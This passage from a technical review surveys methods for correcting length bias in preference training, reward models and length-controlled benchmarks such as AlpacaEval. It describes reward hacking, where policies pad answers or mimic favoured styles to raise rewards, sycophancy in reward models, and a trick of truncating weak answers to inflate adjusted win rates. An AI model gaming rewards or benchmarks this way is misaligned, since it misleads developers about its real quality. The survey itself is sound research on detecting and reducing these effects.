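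Suppose each winner token has a log-ratio of 0.05 and each loser token has 0.02. Leaving out $\beta$, DPO's gap is 8 if the winner has 200 tokens and the loser 100, but only 1 if the lengths are swapped. SamPO gives about 3 in both cases. The direction of DPO's error depends on the sign of the log-ratios. DPO often lowers the probabilities of both winners and losers, which makes their log-ratios negative. With −0.02 per winner token and −0.05 per loser token, the gap is 1 when the winner is longer and 8 when it is shorter, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues describe.

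Their account of the gradient has a similar problem. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a larger reward gap, as the R-DPO example shows, but they treat such pairs as more influential in training. A better argument for a length effect in the loss itself is that longer answers contribute more token terms to each update.

To test their claim, Lu and colleagues made two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each, one where the winner was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B on each with DPO. The model trained on longer winners averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks, close to the 52.0 from training on the full dataset. The model trained on shorter winners averaged 40.6, below the starting model's 49.7, and its score for following precise instructions fell to 6.

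The collapse shows how much the lengths in the training data matter, but it doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the labels. Training only on pairs where the preferred response is shorter would tend to shorten a policy's outputs under any objective, and the two subsets may also differ in topic and quality.

SamPO did well in direct comparisons. The table shows average answer length in tokens and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

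| Method | Tulu 2 13B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 262, 10.0% | 421, 22.9% |
| DPO | 372, 15.0% | 422, 23.2% |
| R-DPO | 250, 13.4% | 377, 27.4% |
| SimPO | 336, 7.8% | 375, 31.3% |
| SamPO | 339, 17.6% | 375, 32.0% |

On Tulu 2, SamPO had the highest win rate of these methods, though its answers were still 29 percent longer than the starting model's. A variant that averages log-ratios instead of sampling them produced shorter answers, at 283 tokens, but won only 14.5 percent of the time. R-DPO kept its answers short but won less often than ordinary DPO. On Llama 3, ordinary DPO didn't lengthen answers, yet all three corrected methods shortened them and improved the win rate.

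SamPO doesn't always produce shorter outputs than DPO. With Pythia 2.8B, it cut the average answer on HH from DPO's 250 tokens to 113 and raised the win rate over the starting model from 74 to 83 percent. On TL;DR, its summaries were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens against 54, and had a higher win rate, 66 percent against 61.

### How normalization can make answers too short

In the same experiments, SimPO's answers on HH averaged fewer than 15 tokens. The SimPO policy replied only "Sure!" where the preferred answer in the data offered to provide some links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79 percent of the time. On TL;DR, SimPO's summaries averaged 32 tokens, some of them were ungrammatical, and they won only 33 percent of comparisons.

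*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. Tokens in a longer coherent answer tend to be easier to predict, perhaps because they have more context. On UltraFeedback, the average log-probability per token rose with length for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. SimPO lowers the rejected answer's average log-probability, and shorter answers already tend to have a lower average. Gupta and colleagues argue that the policy can therefore reduce the loss by learning to cut bad answers short, without learning why they are bad. They call this the URSLA shortcut, for "uncertainty reduction with sequence length assertion".

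The relationship between length and predictability is a conjecture with some empirical support, and the claim that it leads to truncated answers is less certain. The preference pairs are fixed during training, so the policy can't shorten the rejected answers. It can only change the probability of each token, including the one that ends the answer. The argument is stronger for training in rounds, where the policy generates its own rejected answers. SimPO's very short answers on HH fit the explanation, but its longer answers in the Mistral experiments show that normalization doesn't always shorten answers.

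REFA uses length-normalized scores and contrasts all the above-average answers to a prompt with all the below-average ones. It also adds a penalty on ending too soon:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\lambda\sum_{y}P_\theta(\text{end at }|y|)\,\max(0,\,L-|y|)$$

Here $P_\theta(\text{end at }|y|)$ is the probability that the policy ends the answer where it does, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $L$ is the length of the longest answer to the same prompt. If the longest answer has 300 tokens, the multiplier is 200 for a 100-token answer and 50 for a 250-token answer. The penalty applies to both good and bad answers, so it also discourages the policy from stopping after a short, complete answer.

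With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gupta and colleagues report win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 60.3 percent raw and 52.2 percent length-controlled. Both are high for a model of that size, but the 8-point difference suggests that longer answers accounted for part of the raw result. The penalty on stopping early could plausibly have made answers longer.

### Training online without a reference model

SimPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, asked whether its underlying objective also works when the policy writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. They first showed that SimPO's core follows from an objective with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty:

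$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, so the bonus favours a policy that spreads its probability over many answers, and $\alpha$ sets the size of that bonus. The best policy is proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)$. Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model leaves $\alpha$ times the difference between two summed log-probabilities. Length normalization and the margin are practical additions that do not follow from this derivation. Çağatan and Akgün consider normalization necessary because there is no reference model to offset length.

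In online training, the unnormalized bonus directly rewards longer answers. A 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 gets a bonus of $100\alpha$, and a 200-token answer with the same average gets $200\alpha$. The researchers therefore divided the bonus by length in their experiments, which trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts.

Normalization did not make the training stable. At a learning rate that works well with a KL penalty, all three models quickly overoptimized the reward model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized at a rate 20 times lower and failed to beat its starting point with any bonus size tested. The smallest model trained well at a lower rate, but did about equally well without the bonus.

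Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to how the two terms respond when the policy drifts. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but the entropy bonus doesn't, because it rewards answers that the policy finds improbable. They suggest that SimPO avoids the problem offline because its pairs and fixed margin limit how far training can go. They ran each online configuration only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could be due to chance. The study measured overoptimization in general, not how much answers lengthened, but it gives developers good reason not to assume that dividing by length can replace a reference model online.

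### Dividing by length in GRPO

GRPO divides each answer's loss by its token count. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that this weakens the penalty per token on long wrong answers, which can make wrong answers longer. SimPO's gradient contains the same division, so in a pair with a 200-token winner and a 100-token loser, each token in the winner gets half the weight of each token in the loser.

The two methods can still have opposite effects on length, because they usually learn from different answers. In preference data the winning answers tend to be longer, so dividing by length weakens the incentive to write long answers. On mathematics problems the wrong answers are often longer, so dividing by length weakens the penalty on them. *R²PO* (2026) reports that on 100 school mathematics problems, correct answers still averaged 212 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while incorrect ones had grown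 from 281 to 295. The increase is small and comes from a small test, but it is in the expected direction.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* adds that the division favours short answers when most of the policy's answers are correct and long ones when most are wrong. The paper describes the overall effect on GRPO as fairly modest, because the contributions of good and bad answers roughly balance within each step.

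Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO, removes the division by response length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used it to check an earlier finding about how much a policy learns from correct and incorrect answers. The performance trends were the same with and without the division, so unequal weighting by length did not explain them.

### How the objectives compare

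In their January 2026 survey, Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most developers and especially for those concerned about verbosity, for whom they consider DPO unsuitable. SimPO's results on chat benchmarks support using it as a default. Recommending it for verbosity is harder to defend, because SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four original settings and far too short on HH.

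Better preference labels also narrow the gap between methods. When Meng and colleagues repeated their Llama-3-Instruct experiment with ArmoRM instead of PairRM, DPO and SimPO both reached a raw win rate of 47.5 percent. SimPO still had a higher length-controlled win rate, at 53.7 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for DPO and 48.0 percent for R-DPO. Its answers were also shorter than DPO's, averaging 1,777 characters against 2,000.

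Keeping some of the reference model may work better than removing it. Zhao and colleagues treat SimPO's margin as a stand-in for a reference model that always favors the preferred answer by the same amount. They combined this fixed margin with the real reference model's scores in a length-normalized loss. The length-controlled win rate rose from 44.3 to 47.5 percent, and the average answer became slightly shorter. Adding the same mixture to DPO without length normalization lowered the win rate by 1.7 points, so the mixture and the normalization seem to depend on each other.

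A model trained with any of these corrections can still lose abilities that chat benchmarks don't measure. In the original Llama-3-Instruct experiment, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 68.7 percent to 49.8 percent after DPO, 50.7 percent after SimPO and 43.9 percent after R-DPO. With CPO and ORPO, which also train the model to imitate the preferred responses, the score was 67.4 and 64.6 percent.

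## Reward models corrected for length

Developers can also correct the reward model, then use its scores for PPO, best-of-n sampling or labeling pairs for DPO. The simplest correction is to balance the training pairs by length, but this lowered the accuracy of Singhal and colleagues' reward models by about 7 to 9 points. Later methods keep all the pairs and try to remove the effect of length from the score.

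### Separate heads for quality and length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Both are linear layers, or heads, on top of the same language model. During training, the sum of their scores, $r^Q+r^L$, has to predict which answer won. A second loss determines what each head learns:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q,\ell)\big| - \rho(r^L,\ell)$$

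where $\rho$ is the correlation with the number of tokens $\ell$ across a training batch. This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head is uncorrelated with it. The length head can then account for answers that won by being longer, which leaves the quality head to explain the rest. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers discard the length head.

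To compare methods fairly, "ODIN: Disentangled Reward Mitigates Hacking in RLHF" plots each policy's score against the length of its answers across many training configurations. At a given length, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs included a length penalty or a cap on the reward.

A reward can have zero correlation with length and still depend heavily on it, for example by rising with length up to 200 tokens and falling beyond that.

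### Fitting the length bonus as a curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected finished reward models without retraining them. They assume that each score is a true reward plus a bonus $b(\ell)$ that depends only on length. If we average the scores of many answers of similar length, differences in quality should cancel out and leave the bonus. The researchers estimate it with locally weighted regression, which fits a separate line around each length and gives nearby answers the most weight, so the resulting curve can bend. The corrected gap between two answers is

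$$\Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\big[\hat b(\ell_1)-\hat b(\ell_2)\big]$$

Suppose answers of about 1,000 characters score 2.0 on average and answers of about 300 characters score 1.2. If one of the long answers scores 2.5 and one of the short answers scores 1.9, the long answer leads by 0.6. Subtracting the 0.8 difference between the averages from the long answer's score puts it 0.2 behind.

On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across 33 models, compared with 2.2 points for a fixed penalty per character. The method's effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 9. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor. But the method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If the longer answers in the sample are better, the curve includes some of that difference in quality, and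 the correction removes it.

The FiMi-RM method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* also fits a curve, but then retrains the reward model. A small network learns to predict the reward from length alone. The reward model then trains on the preference pairs, with an added penalty when its rewards correlate with that prediction. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little among short answers and too much among long ones.

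The table shows results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on HH. The last two columns describe the answers that each model picked from eight samples.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer winner | Accuracy, shorter winner | Tokens | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 148 | 68.3% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 144 | 69.2% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 115 | 71.4% |
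| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 125 | 72.6% |

FiMi-RM became less accurate on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and more accurate on the others, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers used the reward models to label pairs for DPO, FiMi-RM cut the average answer length from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.6 to 62.2 percent.

### Scoring the same answer under two prompts

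Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, first tested how much their six reward models used the prompt by replacing every prompt in the test set with the words "empty prompt". The models still chose the preferred answer 58 to 65 percent of the time, about as often as with the real prompts, and made the same choice as with the real prompt in at least 88 percent of cases. Length is a likely reason, since the preferred answer was the longer one in 60 percent of pairs. These models also did no better than chance at telling whether an answer met an explicit length limit.

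Their method, Rc-BT, keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. Take a winning answer of 200 words. The researchers add a limit that it breaks, such as 150 words or less, and train the reward model to score the answer higher under the original prompt than under the limited one. For a losing answer they add a limit that it meets, and here the score should be higher with the limit. If $x$ is the original prompt, $x^-$ the prompt with the broken limit and $x^+$ the prompt with the limit that is met, the extra loss for each pair is

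$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x^-,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(x^+,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so the model can't decide by length alone and has to check the length against the instruction. Training needs both comparisons, because with winners alone the model lowered the score whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the answer met it.

Cai and colleagues tested quality judgments on answer pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten to make the better answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. Their length correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 55.6 to 72.4 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for ODIN. In a PPO experiment with a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average answer length fell from 597 to 277, while the win rate over the starting model rose from 40 to 49 percent.

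It is a little surprising that the method helps so much on prompts without a length limit, since the added comparisons don't teach the model how much to value length on those prompts. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to confuse length with quality if it learns to recognize length as a separate attribute.

### Removing a length direction from the activations

In *One Bias After Another*, researchers at Stanford corrected finished reward models by changing their internal activations, the list of numbers that represents an answer just before the last layer turns it into a score. They averaged the activations for verbose correct solutions to mathematics problems and subtracted the average for concise correct solutions. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then removed this direction from the activations $h$ of every new answer:

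$$h' = h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

If the last layer is linear with weights $w$, this subtracts $(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$ from the score. The correction therefore lowers the scores of verbose answers if the model favoured verbosity and raises them if the model penalized it.

The researchers tried this on the five reward models from their mathematics test, where DeBERTa had favoured verbose solutions and the four newer models had favoured concise ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions to problems from GSM8K, a grade-school test set. Correct solutions averaged 171 words, incorrect ones 184, and verbose rewrites of the correct ones 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

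| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The correction closed the gap between DeBERTa's accuracy on concise and verbose solutions, but left its accuracy below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Before the correction, DeBERTa had scored solutions to these problems almost entirely by length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's gap shrank from 25 points to about 6. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only 2 points on verbose solutions, which was not statistically significant.

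The newer models were trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, and the researchers think this curation created a bias against length. That is plausible, though the verbose rewrites may also have contained clutter or new mistakes that deserved a lower score. Even then, it would be hard to justify ranking them below wrong answers.

The length correction did little harm elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, average accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length also fell there, from 0.61 to 0.07. For the four newer models this correlation rose slightly, but the rise was significant only for AllenAI-Llama-8B (from 0.37 to 0.44). The researchers interpret the rise as undoing an overcorrection. But these models tended to score longer answers higher on this benchmark even before the correction, so a penalty for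 verbosity in mathematics doesn't mean they penalize it in general.

They also had the reward models choose among 64 answers to the same prompt. For chat prompts, they built new directions from the longest and shortest samples. The average size of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Judged by length-controlled win rate, four of the five corrected models picked better answers than before, with rates of up to 54 percent, but AllenAI-Llama-8B picked worse ones, at 46 percent. On mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

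Huang and colleagues' fitted curve did worse in this test. Across all prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but within prompts the average rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Some prompts may call for long answers and also receive high scores for other reasons. A curve fitted to all prompts would include that pattern in the length bonus, and subtracting it would penalize long answers to prompts where length had not raised the score. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation within prompts went from +0.09 to −0.23. Best-of-n sampling and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that matters for them. ODIN's loss measures correlation over batches of mixed prompts and could have the same problem.

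### Hedging, agreement and model style

The Stanford researchers applied the same technique to other biases, including one against answers that begin by admitting uncertainty. When only the correct answer was hedged in this way, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After the researchers removed a hedging direction, each model's average penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The corrected models generally still preferred direct wording on questions they had judged correctly, but preferred hedged wording on those they had got wrong.

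Removing a direction completely can also discard useful information. In a related test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and its accuracy. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged.

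Sycophancy was harder to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could answer correctly, the model favoured the user's answer in between 24 percent (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63 percent (DeBERTa) of cases. Removing an agreement direction often reduced agreement with correct suggestions too. On one benchmark, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, but its agreement with correct suggestions on questions it had got wrong itself fell from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. On mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with wrong suggestions more often after the removal.

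Reward models also favoured the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how typical each answer was of each of ten models, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlations were weak, about 0.1, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. A policy could therefore gain reward by imitating that model's phrasing. The researchers suspect that answers from related models are common in the preference data.

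They argue that no single direction can correct this bias, though their evidence is weaker than it is for sycophancy. A classifier could at first identify style from the activations with moderate success, but its performance fell close to chance for most reward models once they removed one direction, much as it did for length.

### Why zero correlation is the wrong target

A correction goes too far if the reward model starts to penalize length, or stops rewarding detail that readers need. Aiming for zero correlation invites the second mistake. Suppose that an answer's quality is $q=c\ell+u$, where $c$ is the real value of an extra token and $u$ is unrelated to length. If the reward model adds a bias of $a$ per token, its score is

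$$r=(a+c)\,\ell+u$$

Only $a$ is a bias, but zero correlation requires removing $c$ as well. The right value of $c$ depends on the prompt. It may be high for a request to compare two treatments, close to zero for a question about a date, and negative when the user wants one sentence.

Preference labels reveal only the sum $a+c$, so separating $a$ from $c$ requires other information. The mathematics test uses correct answers, and Cai and colleagues use explicit length limits. Using ODIN or the fitted curve amounts to assuming that $c$ is zero.

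Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured the harm from overcorrecting for length on WebGPT, with reward models built on Vicuna-7B. They split the test pairs by whether the preferred answer was shorter or longer than the rejected one.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, shorter winner | Errors, longer winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
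| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

ODIN and balancing the pairs both greatly reduced errors on pairs where the shorter response won, but more than doubled errors on pairs where the longer response won. Some of that increase is harmless, because the labels themselves favour length.

Bu and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt. The reward becomes

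$$r(x,y)=r^Q(x,y)+g(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

where $g(x)$ sets how much length should count for that prompt. With PPO, answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the uncorrected reward model and 206 for ODIN. GPT-4o preferred ALBM's answers to the uncorrected model's in 37 percent of comparisons and the reverse in 28 percent. ODIN narrowly lost the same comparison, by 28 percent to 31.

ALBM wasn't more accurate than the uncorrected model in every test. It was slightly less accurate on Stack, and also when the reward models were built on Llama-3-8B or Vicuna-13B. The prompt head learns from the same preference labels, so if raters favour padding in answers to a certain kind of question, $g(x)$ will learn that preference too.

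In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) sampled 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won and had GPT-4o-mini edit the answers in two ways. Some edits changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others kept the length but made the content worse. For 47 percent of the pairs, a reward model reversed its preference in more than half of the versions where only the length had changed. Kim and colleagues relabelled those comparisons to favour the other answer, then trained on them together with the edits that had worse content.

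On pairs where people preferred a clearly shorter answer, the correction raised the reward model's accuracy from 24.9 to 49.3 percent. This test can't detect overcorrection, since a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 percent. The claim that the model kept its general ability is also weak, because its accuracy on RewardBench was close to 50 percent before and after the correction.

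The effect on the policy was more impressive. With PPO, the length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 19.0 to 37.2 percent, and the average answer length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. ODIN shortened answers about as much but reached only 12.2 percent, so shorter answers alone don't explain the gain. Training on pairs that differed only in content may have helped the reward model assess quality in a way that ODIN's training did not.

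### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores in an ensemble. This works well against errors that differ from model to model. Suppose model $m$ gives the score $q+a\ell+e_m$, where $q$ is quality, $a\ell$ is a length bonus that all the models share, and $e_m$ is an error of its own. The average of $M$ models is

$$\bar r=q+a\ell+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}e_m$$

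If the individual errors are independent, averaging divides their variance by $M$ but leaves the length bonus unchanged. This can strengthen the reward's correlation with length. If $q$ and $a\ell$ are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, and each $e_m$ has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.41 for a single model and 0.60 for an average of five. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, because the bonus is the same in every model.

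Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models built on T5, an older language model. Some ensembles combined models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, while others combined models that the researchers had pretrained separately. The individual models were about equally accurate on held-out preferences, but two separately pretrained models picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. The ensembles corrected many of the individual models' errors, and those made of separately pretrained models did better.

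Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that did not address the request. Policies trained for summary quality still became too verbose, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes later work that reduces the compute ensembles need, averages the models' parameters instead of their scores, or seeks more diverse reward signals. The first two approaches don't address the source of a shared length bias if all the models learn from the same preference labels. More diverse signals could help if they come from raters or tests that don't share the preference for length.

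## Benchmarks that adjust for length and style

If a benchmark's judge favours long answers, a model's score can rise because training improved the model or only because it made the answers longer. AlpacaEval, which supplied the win rates for SimPO and related methods, had this problem. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with baseline answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. For each instruction, the judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

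*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a prompt could easily change a model's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information, and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible. The request for detail also raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7 to 24.4 percent, well above the 15.8 percent that an older version of GPT-4 scored without it. A developer who saw a similar gain after preference training could easily have credited the training.

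AlpacaEval's creators did not originally correct for length because, in the data they analysed, people showed biases similar to the judge's. But once developers began competing on the public leaderboard, they could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

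$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b \mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline and $x$ the instruction. The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the general difference in strength between the two models. The second term is the effect of length, where $\ell_m-\ell_b$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off at 1, each further increase in length has less effect. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ allows the two models to respond differently to difficulty.

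To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the remaining prediction over all instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose two models are equally good, so that the first and last terms are zero, and the length coefficient $\phi_m$ is 0.8. On an instruction where the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is $0.8\times\tanh(1)=0.61$. The logistic function turns this into a raw win probability of 65 percent, compared with 50 percent without the length term. An answer two standard deviations longer would raise the raw probability only to 68 percent.

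The adjusted score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50 percent against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30 percent into 70. The researchers estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model. Adding a model therefore doesn't change the scores of earlier ones.

Fitting a separate length coefficient for each model lets developers inflate the adjusted win rate. They could cut the model's weak answers to a few characters and leave intact only the strong answers that are about as long as the baseline's. Because the short answers lose and the answers of equal length win, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent and the adjusted one was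 25.9 percent.

A weak penalty on the size of the length coefficient partly guards against this. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and uses length only to explain what remains. The penalty hardly affected entries that had not been manipulated, and it cut the manipulated score to 12.2 percent, which is still more than three times the raw win rate.

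### How the adjustment changed the results

After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9 percent with the concise prompt to 51.6 percent with the detailed one. Mixtral scored between 23.0 and 23.7 percent with every prompt. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from the detailed prompt, which could reflect useful added information or a bias that the regression did not remove.

The adjustment also changed the order of the leaderboard. Before it, a DPO-trained Mistral model using best-of-16 sampling had a win rate of 34.9 percent, compared with 29.0 percent for Claude 3 Opus. The Mistral model's answers were almost twice as long as Claude's. After the adjustment, the Mistral model scored 30.0 percent and Claude 40.4 percent. Dubois and colleagues think open models may have exploited AlpacaEval's length bias because their developers could use the benchmark as a target.

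Adjusting AlpacaEval for length brought its ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

Arena's scores were not adjusted for length at the time, and its voters also tend to choose longer answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than the voters did, but it can't show that the adjusted win rate measures quality independently of length.

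Dubois and colleagues compared their regression with two simpler corrections. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other calculates separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then combines the two. The third column gives the standard deviation of the win rate across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts, relative to the size of the win rate. The last column gives how many points truncating weak answers adds to the score.

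| Method | Correlation with Arena | Variation across prompts | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Averaging longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The regression did best on the first two measures, but dividing by a function of length was harder to cheat. Averaging the scores for longer and shorter answers was very easy to cheat, because if nearly all of a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's, the score can depend heavily on the few that are longer.

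### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues corrected for length by changing the baseline answers instead of the score. Their method, AdapAlpaca, builds on their view that long answers win mainly because they add information. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer depends on the sum of two parts:

$$Q(y\mid x)\propto D(y\mid x)+H(y\mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, which doesn't depend on length and covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which is measured with conditional entropy and grows with length.

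To test the role of desirability, Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping their entropy close to that of ordinary answers. All of these lost to the ordinary answers, while prompts for relevant or logical answers raised the win rate. This supports the idea that information alone isn't enough for an answer to win. But an answer full of unrelated detail can have as much entropy as an ordinary one, so entropy doesn't measure how much of the information is useful.

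For AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five sets of baseline answers, each covering a 200-word range between 0 and 1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the baseline answer from the same range, so a 150-word answer is no longer judged against a 360-word one.

Hu and colleagues then had 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models judge GPT-4's answers under three prompts. The table compares the win rates over the baseline from the human judgments with those from the automatic scores.

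| Prompt | People, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched baseline | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled win rate differs from people's choices against the ordinary baseline by 7 to 24 points, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the metric has inherent problems. This comparison is unfair because the length-controlled rate isn't meant to predict which answer people would choose when the lengths differ. People's choices against the length-matched baseline are a better test, and there the length-controlled rate is off by 2 to 10 points and AdapAlpaca by about 1. This test is easier for AdapAlpaca, though, because its judge saw the same pairs as the people did and didn't have to predict the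 result at another length.

AdapAlpaca can also be used to estimate how much of DPO's improvement comes from length. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a family of open chat models, before and after DPO. The last two columns, calculated from their win rates, show how much of the AlpacaEval gain remains when the baseline answers are matched for length.

| Model | Average words, before and after DPO | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain on AdapAlpaca | Share left, in points | Share left, in log-odds |
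|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 2 7B | 204, 283 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 68% | 53% |
| TÜLU 2 13B | 193, 277 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 79% | 56% |
| TÜLU 2 70B | 184, 267 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 84% | 67% |

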